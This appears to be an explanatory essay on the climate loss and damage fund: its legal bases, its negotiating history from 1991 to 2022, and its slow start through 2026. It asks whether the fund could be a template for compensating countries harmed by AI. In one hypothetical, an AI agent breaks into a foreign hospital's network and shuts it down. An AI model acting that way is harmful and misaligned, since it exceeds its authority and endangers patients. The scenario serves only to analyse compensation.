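# The climate loss and damage fund as a model for compensating countries harmed by AI

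## What does it mean to compensate a country for loss and damage?

Climate change is a familiar example of some countries gaining most from an activity while others bear much of its harm. Burning coal, oil and gas made the industrial countries rich, but the rising seas and heavier storms that result hit hardest in small islands and poor states that burned very little. Climate negotiators use the term "loss and damage" for harm from climate change that countries did not or could not avoid by cutting emissions or adapting. *A climate loss and damage fund that works* (Pill and Hammersley, 2024), a policy brief for the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, cites an estimate that 55 climate-vulnerable countries lost about $525 billion between 2000 and 2019, around a fifth of their GDP over the period. The estimate comes from an association of those countries, which are seeking compensation,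 but even half that amount would be a large loss.

Artificial intelligence could produce a similar pattern. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose models. These frontier developers bring profits, tax revenue and regulatory power to their home states. A country with no such company can still suffer when a model built elsewhere helps someone attack its hospitals, or when software takes over work that its people used to sell abroad. Such an exposed country bears the risk but has little say over it. Countries at the 2022 UN climate talks agreed to create a fund for climate harm, and one option is to copy it for AI. Whether that would work depends first on what "compensate" means, because people use the word for several different transactions.

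### What remains after cutting emissions and adapting

Lowland is an imaginary poor river country with four million people and a negligible share of the world's past emissions. One August, the heaviest rain on record bursts the river embankment. The flood kills 200 people, wrecks $300 million worth of houses, roads and crops, and washes away an inhabited island with its temple and graveyard.

Governments have two ways to prevent such a disaster, mitigation and adaptation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, defines both in *Annex I*, the glossary to its 2023 synthesis report. Mitigation is human action to reduce emissions or to enhance the sinks that absorb them. Adaptation is adjustment to the actual or expected climate in order to moderate harm. For Lowland, mitigation would have happened almost entirely in other countries' power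 stations, and might have made such rain rarer or lighter. Adaptation would have meant a higher embankment, flood warnings, and perhaps moving the islanders in time. Loss and damage is the harm that neither prevents. Diplomats call this sequence "avert, minimise, address".

The IPCC distinguishes two kinds of limits to adaptation. At a soft limit, options may exist but are not currently available. Lowland's engineers, for example, knew how to raise its embankment, but the treasury could not pay for it. At a hard limit, no adaptive action could prevent the intolerable risk, as when the sea will cover an island whatever anyone builds. The difference matters in arguments about money, because at a soft limit a rich country can say that Lowland should have raised the embankment, and Lowland can answer that nobody would finance it.

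Governments have never formally agreed on a definition of loss and damage, and its border with adaptation is blurred. If Lowland rebuilds the embankment two metres higher, the work is both repair and preparation for the next flood, but an accountant still has to classify the spending. The IPCC reports that researchers use "Loss and Damage", with capitals, for the political debate in the UN talks, and "losses and damages" for the harm itself. According to the Loss and Damage Collaboration, many people who work on the subject want the capitalised term to cover policies and action at every level, from a village upwards.

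### Loss, damage and things without a price

Puig (2022), in *Re-conceptualizing climate change-driven "loss and damage"*, distinguishes loss from damage by whether the harm can be repaired. Damage can be repaired, as with Lowland's roads and houses, while loss, such as the 200 deaths and the destroyed graveyard, cannot. Puig attributes damage to insufficient or ineffective adaptation, and loss to adaptation that had reached its limits. This account of the causes seems too neat, since one failed embankment caused both in Lowland, but the basic distinction holds.

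Puig concludes from this that the cost of loss is largely inconsequential, whereas damage costs several hundred billion dollars a year by the estimates he cites. He bases this partly on the fact that the studies of loss he reviewed hardly mention finance, which is weak evidence because the researchers may not have asked about it. He is more persuasive when he argues that the dispute over who should pay for damage delays work on loss, where researchers are still trying to find out what helps.

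Climate officials also sort harm by whether it has a price. The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which the talks take place, defines economic losses as losses of resources, goods and services that people commonly trade in markets (*Non-economic losses in the context of the work programme*). All other losses are non-economic. Examples in the UNFCCC's *Non-Economic Losses* (2024) include life, health and mobility for individuals; territory, cultural heritage and identity for a society; and biodiversity for the environment.

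Some things that have a market price cannot be restored, such as farmland that the river carried off. Others can recover even though they have no price, as a belt of mangroves may do by regrowing.

Economists can estimate a monetary value for some things that are not bought and sold. The UNFCCC synopsis describes a study by Quah and Chia that valued the health costs of a given rise in Singapore's air pollution at roughly $3.75 billion, about 2 per cent of gross national product in 2009. The study valued deaths using other research on what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying early. A ministry can use such a number to decide how much to spend on cleaner air, but it is a much poorer guide to what anyone owes a bereaved family. The synopsis recommends several measures of non-economic loss instead of a single total.

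### Liability

Lowland can receive money after the flood on three grounds: liability, solidarity or pooled insurance. Liability is a legal duty to remedy harm one has caused. Suppose Lowland brings a claim against Northland, an invented industrial state with large past emissions.

State responsibility is the body of international rules on what a state owes when it breaks an obligation. A state that does so must end the breach and make full reparation for the injury it caused.

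Attribution means tracing a harm to its cause, and then to the actors behind that cause. Lawyers also use the word more narrowly, to mean treating an act or a failure to act as a state's own.

The International Court of Justice explained how these rules apply to climate change in an advisory opinion of July 2025. According to the Court, Lowland would have to show that Northland breached a duty, for instance by failing to take measures within its power to prevent significant harm to the climate, because emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself the wrongful act. Even if private companies produced the emissions, Northland would be responsible for its own failure to regulate them.

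Lowland would then need to show what the Court calls "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. This means establishing whether the flood can be attributed to climate change, and how much of the resulting damage can be attributed to Northland. Science can often help with the first question, but Lowland would have to establish Northland's share of the $300 million on the facts of its own case.

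If its claim succeeded, Lowland could seek restitution (rebuilding the roads, restoring the wetland), compensation for damage that an assessor can value in money, or satisfaction, such as a formal apology. Under Article 31 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), injury includes moral as well as material damage, so Lowland could also claim for the dead and the graveyard, even though no payment restores them. If the evidence leaves the extent of the damage uncertain, a court may in exceptional cases award a lump sum. These remedies depend on a court being able to hear the case, which for international courts generally requires the accused state's consent.

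### Solidarity payments

A solidarity payment is money given to a harmed country without the giver admitting that it owes the money. Northland may contribute, and so may a country that emitted almost nothing. Lowland has to show that the flood happened and how much harm it did, but no one has to show what caused the rain.

One existing scheme is the European Union Solidarity Fund, which Pill and Hammersley treat as a partial model for the climate fund. It pays a country according to the share of national income that a disaster cost it, up to a ceiling per country, and spends at most €500 million a year in total. Under a similar fund with a ceiling of $20 million, Lowland would receive at most $20 million towards its $300 million. Pill and Hammersley think such a cap saves money and also makes it easier to live with uncertainty about how much of a particular disaster is due to climate change,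 because donors who cover only part of the loss don't have to settle that question.

The drawback for Lowland is that it can apply and plead for money but has no legal claim to a larger sum, or to any sum if the donors stop giving. The climate fund agreed in 2022 works the same way, with voluntary contributions that are not based on liability.

### Pooled insurance

With pooled insurance, Lowland pays for its own protection. It and its neighbours pay premiums into a common pool, which pays out to any of them hit by a disaster. Some of these policies are parametric, meaning that the payout depends on the severity of the event rather than on an inspection of the losses.

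Jamaica's experience is a real case close to Lowland's. Jamaica became a founding member of CCRIF, a Caribbean insurance pool, in 2007, and held separate policies against cyclones, extreme rainfall and earthquakes. When Hurricane Melissa crossed the island in October 2025, modelled losses automatically triggered a $70.8 million payout under the cyclone policy. A few days later, CCRIF (2025) announced a further $21.1 million under the rainfall policy, for a total of $91.9 million. The first $8 million reached the government on 3 November, within a week of the storm. No one had to assess the damage on the ground (Bolivar, 2025, *CCRIF SPC to disburse US$70.8 million to Jamaica following Hurricane Melissa*).

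In Lowland's flood, Lowland is entitled to the agreed sum if a rainfall reading or model result exceeds the threshold in the contract. It can claim no more than that sum, and it gets nothing if the embankment gave way under rain slightly below the threshold. Northland pays nothing unless it chooses to subsidise the premiums, which is a strange outcome if the complaint was that Northland caused the harm. A pool also cannot do much about near-certain harm, because there is no risk left to spread when the sea is bound to cover an island. Puig likewise judges risk-based measures unsuitable for irreparable loss.

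Only a liability payment is compensation in the strict sense, because the party that did the harm pays it for that reason. A solidarity payment is closer to aid, and an insurance payout is closer to a country's own savings. The distinction matters a good deal to people who want someone to admit fault, though it may seem academic to officials in a finance ministry, since any of the three can pay to rebuild a bridge.

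### Incident, disruption, catastrophe

AI harm to a country can be an incident, a disruption or a catastrophe, and the most suitable basis for compensation may differ among the three.

An AI incident is a discrete harmful event. Suppose a company in Northland runs an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, and the agent breaks into the network of Lowland's main hospital and shuts it down for a week. Lowland can list the injured patients and the repair costs, and investigators may be able to trace the incident to one operator and one model. The cause could therefore be easier to establish than that of the flood, which resulted from emissions from countless sources over more than a century. A liability claim against the company is at least conceivable, and insurers might be willing to price the risk. A claim against Northland itself is harder. The Court's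 statements about a state's failure to regulate private actors applied duties it had already found in climate treaties and customary law, so Lowland would first have to identify a comparable duty that covers AI. If patients died, part of the harm is loss, which no award can reverse.

An AI disruption is a gradual economic or social loss. Suppose a country, Lowland, earns a tenth of its export income by answering telephones and keeping books for foreign firms. Over six years, the clients move this work to AI systems and Lowland loses 50,000 jobs. The loss has no single date and probably no wrongdoer, since each client lawfully bought a cheaper service. Competition from other countries and bad management will have played some part. Some Lowlanders will also have gained from AI, so even the size of the net loss is open to dispute.

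Slow climate harm such as sea level rise has some of these features, but the Court noted that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present. There is no agreed unit for measuring a state's contribution to Lowland's lost jobs. Because that makes a liability claim hard to establish, a solidarity payment seems more suitable, or a share of AI revenue that governments agree on in advance.

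An AI catastrophe is a loss so large that no payer or institution could restore the victims. Suppose someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen, and the epidemic kills a fifth of the people in Lowland and a fifth of those in Northland. Liability, solidarity and insurance all require a solvent payer, but Northland's treasury is in ruins and every member of the insurance pool has claimed in the same month. A disaster confined to Lowland would also be a catastrophe if it killed most of the population. Northland could then afford to pay, and might be willing to, but hardly anyone would be left to receive the money.

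## How did the climate talks arrive at a fund without liability?

Small island states first asked for money for climate harm in 1991, while governments were still drafting the UN climate treaty. Their proposal combined all three grounds for payment. They called it insurance, it would have compensated victims of sea level rise, and each rich country would have paid partly according to its wealth. Over the next three decades, vulnerable countries gave up compulsory payments and the word "compensate". In return they got a phrase in a decision, then a committee, an article in a treaty, and finally a fund.

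### The insurance pool of 1991

Vanuatu submitted a proposal on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), the negotiating bloc of low-lying countries. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Consolidated Working Document* (1991) includes it as an annex, in the square brackets that mark wording not yet agreed. Under the annex, an International Climate Fund would pay for measures against climate harm in general, and a separate International Insurance Pool would "compensate" the poor island and coastal states most at risk for their losses from sea level rise.

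Insurance was an odd name for Vanuatu's proposed pool, because the island states would have held the policies while the industrialised countries paid the premiums. In the Caribbean pool that paid Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa, the governments that hold the policies pay the premiums themselves.

Vanuatu took the formula for dividing the bill from the 1963 Brussels Supplementary Convention, a treaty under which states jointly top up compensation for nuclear accidents. Each industrialised country's share would be:

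½ × (its national product ÷ the group's national product) + ½ × (its CO₂ emissions ÷ the group's CO₂ emissions)

Suppose the industrialised countries owed $20 billion, and Northland had 10 per cent of the group's income and 20 per cent of its emissions. Northland would pay 15 per cent, or $3 billion. If it had first halved its emissions while nobody else changed theirs, its share of emissions would have been about 11 per cent and it would have paid about $2.1 billion. The proposers pointed to this incentive in the notes to AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991). The incentive was weaker than this example suggests, because the formula counted only emissions in the year before the contribution, not earlier ones. A country that had grown rich on coal and then switched to nuclear power would have paid less than an equally rich country still burning coal.

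The formula also meant that a claimant would not have to prove that Northland's emissions had flooded a particular island. The claimant would have to show that it had lost something to the rising sea, but governments would already have agreed on who paid.

The proposers limited what rich countries would have to pay in several ways. Nobody would contribute for the first ten years after the treaty came into force, or for longer if the sea was still rising more slowly than an agreed rate. No island could claim until the global sea level had passed agreed marks and the sea around the insured area had risen by an agreed amount. If claims exceeded the money in the pool, claimants would share what there was. The pool's managers would also consider whether a claimant could reasonably have prevented the loss, including whether it had the money to do so. A country like Lowland, which knew how to raise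 its embankment but could not afford to, would therefore probably have kept its claim.

United Nations University's *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*, written by one of the scheme's proponents, calculated that $1 billion invested in 2003 at a real interest rate of 5 per cent would grow to $4.3 billion in thirty years. But the annex left blank every sea-level threshold and the percentage of national product that rich countries would owe, so a finance minister could not have worked out what the scheme would cost.

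The same proponent gives a procedural explanation for the scheme's failure. At the last negotiating session, in New York in May 1992, negotiators removed all the annexes on matters of substance because too little time remained before the signing in Rio. Some countries also thought that the treaty should not contain detailed mechanisms at all. *Nomen est Omen!*, a history of the issue by Müller, the director of the research group Oxford Climate Policy, attributes the failure largely to the explicit references to "compensation" and "liability". The annex mentions liability only in the name of the nuclear convention, but it mentions compensation more than once. Since the other annexes were also removed, the wording cannot be the whole explanation. But AOSIS intended to bring the scheme back, which gave its supporters a reason to blame the lack of time.

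The treaty kept very little of the pool. Article 4.8 requires the parties to fully consider what vulnerable countries need, including insurance, and Article 4.4 requires developed countries to help those countries pay for adaptation.

### A phrase, then a committee

AOSIS was still citing the 1991 pool in a 2002 submission. The words "loss and damage" first appeared in a decision of the yearly conference (COP) in 2007, in Bali, where governments agreed to consider "means to address loss and damage" in particularly vulnerable developing countries. AOSIS (2008) quoted this wording as the basis for a new proposal. The Bali wording committed nobody to pay, and it appeared in a list of actions on adaptation, next to disaster risk reduction.

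According to *Reading Between the Red Lines* (Burkett, 2016), the new AOSIS proposal had three parts: insurance against severe weather, payment for unavoidable harm such as slow sea level rise, and help with assessing and managing risk. Rich countries could accept the insurance and the help with risk. Most of the opposition over the next seven years was to the payments, which AOSIS called rehabilitation and compensation.

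Meanwhile the talks advanced in small steps. In Cancún in 2010, governments launched a work programme on loss and damage. In Doha in 2012, they adopted the first COP decision devoted to the subject and promised to set up "institutional arrangements, such as an international mechanism" the following year.

Negotiators kept the promise in Warsaw in November 2013 by creating the Warsaw International Mechanism, a day after the conference should have ended. A typhoon had just struck the Philippines. Khor considered the mechanism the meeting's main achievement in *Overview of the Warsaw Conference (COP19) Outcomes*. According to Zhu, in *COP 19 establishes Warsaw international mechanism for loss and damage*, the last dispute was between developing countries and the United States over the word "under". The final draft placed the mechanism under the Cancún Adaptation Framework, the existing programme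 on adaptation.

The word "under" mattered because rich countries could answer loss and damage with the adaptation aid they already gave if it was a branch of adaptation, whereas somebody would have to decide who paid for it if it was a separate problem. The United States got the wording it wanted. Developing countries got an acknowledgement in the preamble of the decision, UNFCCC's *Warsaw international mechanism for loss and damage associated with climate change impacts* (2013), that loss and damage "in some cases involves more than" what adaptation can reduce. The arrangement was also temporary, with a review to follow.

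Governments asked the Warsaw Mechanism, which is run by an Executive Committee, to improve knowledge of how to manage climate risk, bring the relevant organisations together, and enhance action and support. Its first two-year work plan included migration and displacement. None of these tasks involves collecting contributions, judging claims or paying them, and Burkett notes that the mechanism had no clear source of funding.

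### Article 8 and the sentence beside it

Before the 2015 Paris conference, the small islands and the least developed countries refused to sign an agreement without a separate article on loss and damage. The developed countries, especially the United States, refused any article that might lead to liability and compensation.

Burkett writes that the rich countries feared unlimited liability. The fear was understandable, because emissions have accumulated for more than a century, the harm will keep growing, and a state that accepted liability for one flood would have difficulty refusing it for the next. The Obama administration also had a domestic reason to resist liability, since a treaty with new financial obligations would probably have needed the consent of a hostile Senate.

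Vulnerable countries were less united. Not all of them insisted on compensation, but many did not want to rule it out when the forecasts were so bad. They also believed they were owed something because they had done least to cause the warming. A right to payment would also not depend on a donor's annual budget.

Early drafts included one option with liability and compensation and another that did not mention loss and damage. During the conference, the United States signalled that it could accept an article on loss and damage if it did not expose the country to claims, and the two sides settled on that basis.

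In Article 8 of the Paris Agreement, the parties recognise the importance of averting, minimising and addressing loss and damage, adopt the Warsaw Mechanism, and agree to work together on the problem "as appropriate". Müller regards this wording as partly a step backwards, because the Warsaw decision concerned addressing harm, whereas "averting" and "minimising" bring back emission cuts and adaptation. A chapter in *Loss and Damage from Climate Change* is harsher, arguing that Article 8 hardly goes further than Article 4.4 of the 1992 treaty.

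A 5 December draft of the Paris Agreement still had bracketed wording on financial support for loss and damage, but the final Article 8 contains nothing on funding, and the finance article covers only emission cuts and adaptation. A proposed body to help people displaced by climate change was reduced to a task force.

The promise to the rich countries is in paragraph 51 of the decision adopting the Paris Agreement, where the parties agree that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The same sentence is paragraph 52 in an early version from the UNFCCC.

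A draft of 10 December paired this exclusion with a clause protecting existing rights under international law. Negotiators then dropped that clause, a loss for the vulnerable countries, but they put the exclusion in the decision rather than the treaty. Burkett thinks the result may on balance have been a win for the advocates of loss and damage. A COP decision binds states only where a provision of the treaty gives it legal force, and she finds no such provision here.

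A court would probably still use the sentence to interpret Article 8, because all the parties agreed on it when they adopted the treaty. So it would be hard to persuade judges that Article 8 obliges Northland to pay Lowland. But the sentence applies only to Article 8, so claims based on other rules remain open. St Lucia's minister James Fletcher made this point during the conference, saying "We believe we already have avenues for liability and compensation under international law". He wanted to avoid giving them up. The world court's 2025 opinion, which rests partly on customary law, supports his reading.

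Nicaragua and Bolivia complained about the sentence in Paris. Adrián Martínez Blanco, of the Costa Rican group La Ruta del Clima, later called it "one of the most negative moments in climate diplomacy" for the people most at risk (Martínez Blanco, 2021, in *Loss and Damage*).

### Technical help and a dialogue

Fear of liability seems not to have been the only obstacle to a fund, because money did not become easier to discuss in the first several years after Paris.

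When governments reviewed the Warsaw Mechanism in Madrid in 2019, they added the Santiago Network, which is meant to connect vulnerable countries with organisations that can give them technical help. Lowland could ask it for engineers to survey the embankment, but would have to find the money for the repairs elsewhere. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–20 November 2022* (2022) records that three years later delegates were still adopting the network's terms of reference and beginning to look for an organisation to host it.

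The no-liability sentence had been in place for six years by the 2021 Glasgow conference, where the Group of 77 and China (G77), the main bloc of developing countries, proposed a finance facility for loss and damage. The United States and the European Union opposed it, and the conference ended with the Glasgow Dialogue, a series of discussions about funding that was to run until 2024.

### Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022

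The following summer, floods in Pakistan displaced nearly 8 million people. A World Bank assessment cited by Climate Focus (2022) put the damage and economic losses at over $30 billion and the cost of rebuilding at over $16 billion. Pakistan spoke for the G77 that year, and on the bloc's behalf it asked for loss and damage funding to be added to the agenda of COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt.

The bargaining over that agenda went on until the opening day. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-seventh session* (2023) lists seven items proposed by different countries, of which only the loss and damage item got onto the agenda. Those left off included another G77 item, on adaptation finance. The President of the conference, Egypt's foreign minister Sameh Shoukry, announced the conditions. The outcomes would rest on cooperation and "would not involve liability or compensation",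 and governments would aim for a decision by 2024 at the latest. A footnote left everyone free to raise similar issues later.

So the G77 had accepted the exclusion before negotiations on the item began, and by then it had received only a place on the agenda and two years of talks in return. Many rich countries would have been happy to use the full two years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2022) reported on 12 November that one developed country wanted "time to get it right". Developing countries replied that the discussion had already lasted more than a decade.

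On 15 November the G77 and China submitted a draft, *Matters Related to Funding Arrangements for Responding to Loss and Damage* (2022), that called for a fund inside the treaty's financial system, open to all developing countries, with money from developed countries. The draft refers to "historical responsibilities" but does not use the words "liability" or "compensation". According to the Quaker UN Office (QUNO, 2022), most developed countries had originally wanted to use existing channels or institutions outside the UN climate treaties.

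The EU broke the deadlock late on Thursday 17 November. Its climate chief, Frans Timmermans, offered to support a new fund if it had a "broad donor base", and asked negotiators to look at sources such as levies on aviation, shipping and fossil fuels. According to Climate Home News' *Cop27 bulletin*, vulnerable countries and most rich ones liked the offer, China and the Gulf states pushed back, and the United States kept quiet. The offer met resistance because China has no duty under the climate treaties to finance other countries, and a broad donor base suggested, as Dawn's *EU agrees to climate damage fund, energising bogged-down COP27 talks* (2022) pointed out, that high-emitting emerging economies would have to contribute.

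IDDRI, a French policy institute, reports that critics accused the EU of trying to split the G77. Whatever the EU intended, the offer appealed to some G77 members and threatened others. It also left the United States isolated, according to Table.Media's *Table.Briefing*.

The conference closed more than 39 hours late, and the last changes concerned who could receive money. MyJoyOnline (2022) quotes a draft of 19 November in which the funding was for "developing countries". The next day governments adopted UNFCCC's *Funding arrangements for responding to loss and damage* (2022), which limited the funding to developing countries "that are particularly vulnerable". Nobody defined the phrase, so Pakistan, where floods had greatly strengthened the case for the fund, could not be certain of qualifying.

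| | Insurance pool, 1991 | G77 draft, 15 November 2022 | Decision, 20 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Industrialised countries | Developed countries | A "wide variety of sources" |
| Size of each payment | A formula of income and emissions | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who receives | The most vulnerable small island and low-lying states | All developing countries | Particularly vulnerable developing countries |
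| Harm covered | Sea level rise | Sudden and slow harm, economic and non-economic | Sudden and slow harm, economic and non-economic |
| Reason for paying | Compensation | Equity and historical responsibilities | Urgent need, on the understanding that no liability is involved |

Governments asked a Transitional Committee of 24 members, 14 of them from developing countries, to design the fund. The committee had to reach its recommendations by consensus, so every donor on it had a veto. Countries adopted its design a year later, on the opening day of COP28 in Dubai.

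### Was liability the price of the fund?

The best evidence that governments deliberately excluded liability is in the UNFCCC's documents. The G77 got its agenda item on the understanding that it would not involve liability, and governments expressly recalled the paragraph recording this understanding in the preamble of the decision that created the fund. The decision does not contain the words "liability" or "compensation", which may be why Energy Monitor reported that the fund made rich countries financially liable, but the reference in the preamble suggests otherwise.

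Müller also thinks that fear of liability had most likely blocked progress for twenty years. He notes that the fear persisted after liability was excluded. In Dubai, the US climate envoy John Kerry kept calling the new body the "climate impact response" fund, and Müller suggests adopting a name like that if it would get the Americans to contribute properly.

But the vulnerable countries had already accepted the exclusion of liability in Paris, and in return they got an article with no money. In Glasgow they asked again, with the exclusion in force, and the rich countries still refused. By the time Timmermans made his offer in Sharm el-Sheikh, liability had been excluded from the talks for eleven days. He asked for more donors, and the final text also had fewer recipients than the G77 wanted. Dropping liability was probably necessary, because no rich government ever offered a fund without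 that condition, but it was far from sufficient. The floods, the unity of the G77 and the EU's change of position mattered at least as much.

The fate of the 1991 pool also fits this. The pool required no finding of fault and no proof against any particular country, and it limited what rich countries would pay, so it already met most of the objections to liability. Negotiators dropped it anyway. Some of the resistance was probably to paying under any kind of obligation, and legal liability was the most respectable reason to give. A more generous reading would put more weight on the figures left blank and the shortage of time.

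### Did vulnerable countries give away too much?

In *Evading Climate Liability*, an essay for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation in Germany, Apoorva Dhingra criticizes the fund for having no binding basis. Without one, she writes, how much rich countries contribute, and how often, will depend on their willingness and not on what vulnerable countries need. She expects the fund to be short of money, as the adaptation funds have always been. She also thinks that acknowledging a wrong is an important part of repairing it, especially for losses that money cannot replace, and that a fund on these terms is charity.

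Her point about money is sound and matters to a country planning its recovery, but her legal conclusion goes too far. She places the no-liability sentence in Article 8 itself and infers that it frees the former colonial powers from ever being liable for their emissions. The sentence is in the accompanying decision, and it does not bar claims under other rules of international law.

Those claims may still have become harder to bring in practice. Burkett warns that, although nothing legally prevents states from raising liability again, doing so could have substantial political consequences because the compromise depends on trust between the two sides. A small state takes a risk if it sues a large donor while applying to a fund that the donor supports.

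The larger concession was giving up compulsory contributions. A government can owe a fixed yearly sum without admitting fault, as every United Nations member does with its dues, and Vanuatu's formula would have worked similarly. By 2022 even the G77's draft contained no formula. Timmermans's suggestion of levies on aviation, shipping and fossil fuels came closest to a compulsory source of money in the final bargaining, but governments reduced it in the decision to a mention of "innovative sources" for the committee to consider.

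## How does the climate fund work, and how much has it paid?

By November 2026, four years after governments agreed to create it, the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage had paid nothing to any country. Donors had pledged $822 million, and developing countries had asked for $2.8 billion. The Fund's board had put off its first grants until a meeting in Manila on 15–18 December. The delay comes partly from rules that governments adopted at COP28 in Dubai in 2023 and partly from how little money they have paid in since.

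### A board of 26

The Fund operates under a governing instrument, which appears in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-eighth session* (2024). A 26-member board runs the Fund, with 12 seats for developed countries and 14 for developing countries. Of the 14, Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have three each, small island states and the least developed countries have two each, and one goes to a developing country outside those groups.

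Developing countries cannot pass decisions with this majority alone. The board decides by consensus, and if consensus fails, a proposal needs four-fifths of the members present and voting. With all 26 voting, that means 21 votes, so the developing countries need the support of at least seven of the 12 developed members. Any six members can block a decision. Donors would have had a veto in practice under almost any voting rule, because contributions are voluntary and a donor that disliked the board's decisions could stop giving.

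Governments invited the World Bank to host the Fund for a four-year interim period. As trustee, the Bank receives, invests and pays out the contributions. It also houses the secretariat, the staff in Washington who process requests. The board, which has its legal home in the Philippines, decides who gets the money. According to ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026), the argument for using the Bank was that it would be "much easier and faster" than building new arrangements.

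The invitation came with eleven conditions. The conditions included letting the Fund set its own eligibility rules and letting every developing country draw on it directly, without going through a development bank or a UN agency. An independent assessment of how well the Bank performs as host must begin by the board's first meeting of 2027. Governments will then decide whether to keep the Bank as host or make the Fund an independent institution.

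Direct access is already in dispute. Under the agreement between the board and the Bank, a national or regional body can receive money if its safeguards are "functionally equivalent" to those of the development banks, and the Bank must be satisfied with how the board judges this. The Bank was not satisfied, according to *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026), an account of the July 2026 meeting for the Third World Network, a Malaysian advocacy group. Hong relies on unnamed sources for this and spoke at the meeting for environmental groups, so the Bank might well describe the dispute differently.

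The dispute delayed a small programme to help countries prepare their requests. Third World Network puts the programme's budget at $7.5 million a year, with up to $250,000 for each country. In July, South Africa's board member, Richard Sherman, proposed avoiding the Bank's test by having the co-chairs sign the agreements with countries themselves. The European Union's and France's members objected, and the board suspended the agenda item. The deadline for the first round of requests had already passed when the board suspended it, so countries had written their requests without this help.

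### Who may apply and who should pay

The governing instrument keeps the 2022 restriction to developing countries "that are particularly vulnerable" and still does not define the phrase. But the board has said that all developing-country governments may apply for money paid directly into their budgets during the fund's start-up phase. UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage and guidance to the Fund* (2026) shows that governments recorded this "with appreciation" at COP30 in 2025. Pakistan has since filed three requests, and a Pakistani official sits on the board. The board reserves at least half the start-up money for small island states and the least developed countries.

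The Dubai decision asks for contributions in careful language that creates no debt. Governments "urge" developed countries to continue to provide support and "encourage" other countries to provide it "on a voluntary basis". They also "invite" contributions, with developed countries "continuing to take the lead". The word "continue" helps the donors, because it implies that they are already doing what the decision asks. A footnote adds that the main paragraph does not affect anyone's position in other negotiations. Whether rich countries owe the money under some other rule is a separate legal question.

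The two verbs avoided a dispute over whether China and the Gulf states should have to contribute. The 1992 treaty required the countries that were rich at the time to provide finance. China has since become the largest emitter, and some Gulf states are now richer per person than several of the donors. The phrase "on a voluntary basis" allows such countries to contribute without conceding that they owe anything. The United Arab Emirates, which hosted COP28, did so, and its $100 million makes it one of the largest contributors, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million*. Germany pledged $98.4 million, France $53 million and the United Kingdom $52 million. China and Saudi Arabia do not appear in any of the lists of new pledges that governments welcomed at the 2023, 2024 and 2025 conferences.

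The dispute resumed at the July 2026 board meeting. A draft fundraising plan used the word "encouraging" for new contributions. Saudi Arabia's member pressed for "urging", the stronger verb that the Dubai decision uses only for developed countries, and the developed countries' members resisted. According to Hong, Saudi Arabia argued that developed countries have a duty to provide finance because of their historical responsibility. The final text used "urging". Other developing countries backed Saudi Arabia, which suggests that the small islands and poorest states still prefer siding with the oil exporters to asking them for money.

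The United States was among the countries that offered money in Dubai, but in March 2025 the Trump administration withdrew from the Fund's board, so the next round of fundraising will probably not include the world's largest economy.

### From a flood to a decision

Suppose that Lowland's embankment burst in August 2025. The Fund was not yet taking requests and was still preparing its first grant programme, officially called the Barbados Implementation Modalities after the country where the board had agreed on it that April. In Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year*, board member Thompson recalled that the members had no consensus the day before the meeting was due to end, and then heard they might be locked in the room until they reached one.

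The first call for requests opened on 1 December 2025. The Daily Tribune (2025), a Philippine newspaper, reported that the programme would offer grants of $5 million to $20 million each. Lowland could therefore ask for at most $20 million in one request, a fifteenth of the flood's $300 million cost. It could file several requests, as Pakistan did, but so many countries are applying that it would be lucky to have one approved.

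Lowland's finance ministry would then choose how to receive the money. It could ask for payment straight into the national budget. *From plans to action* (Loss and Damage Collaboration, 2026) reports that the board settled the terms for this only in April 2026. The ministry could instead name a national or regional body, in which case the Bank's test of equivalent safeguards would apply. Or it could work through an international agency, as Pakistan did when it named the UN Development Programme as partner for one of its requests. The agency route is the easiest to get past the Bank, but governments set up direct access so that countries would not have to depend on international agencies.

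The deadline for requests was 15 June 2026. Almost 100 of the 176 requests arrived that day, the Pakistani board member Ali Tauqeer Sheikh told Dawn (*Frontline communities face longer wait for funds*, 2026). The secretariat checks each request and sends comments back to the applicant. When the board met three weeks later, the secretariat had finished checking four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, which together asked for $77.4 million.

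If the board had approved those four in July, it would have committed 31 per cent of the $250 million then available for the whole programme before anyone had assessed most of the other 172. The members instead asked the secretariat to put together a "starter package" for the next meeting, and moved that meeting from October to December to allow time for the work. According to Hong, the members from developed countries had wanted to wait until the meeting after that.

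The secretariat has to choose a varied starter package. The requests in it should show different ways of responding to loss and damage and test different routes for the money. If another river country had already asked for a similar embankment through the same agency, Lowland's request might have to wait, however good it was. Ruleta Camacho-Thomas of Antigua and Barbuda told the board that choosing the first projects before members had seen the rest was neither fair nor equitable. She blamed the shortage of money and described the Fund as "woefully undercapitalized".

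A decision in December 2026 would come 16 months after Lowland's flood, and the money would come later still, once the two sides had signed an agreement. Jamaica received its first insurance money within a week of Hurricane Melissa, but more than a year after the storm it was still waiting for an answer from the Fund. Insurance gives a treasury cash for the emergency, while the Fund is meant to pay for recovery. Even so, many families would have rebuilt or left before a grant reached them.

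### What is in the account

In July the board raised the start-up money from $250 million to $342 million. According to the Fund's own account of the meeting, 119 countries submitted 176 requests for about $2.8 billion (FRLD, 2026).

| | Amount | Share of the $2.8 billion requested |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged since 2023 | $822 million | 29% |
| Available at the World Bank, 7 July 2026 | $474 million | 17% |
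| Allocated to the start-up phase | $342 million | 12% |
| Paid to countries by November 2026 | $0 | 0% |

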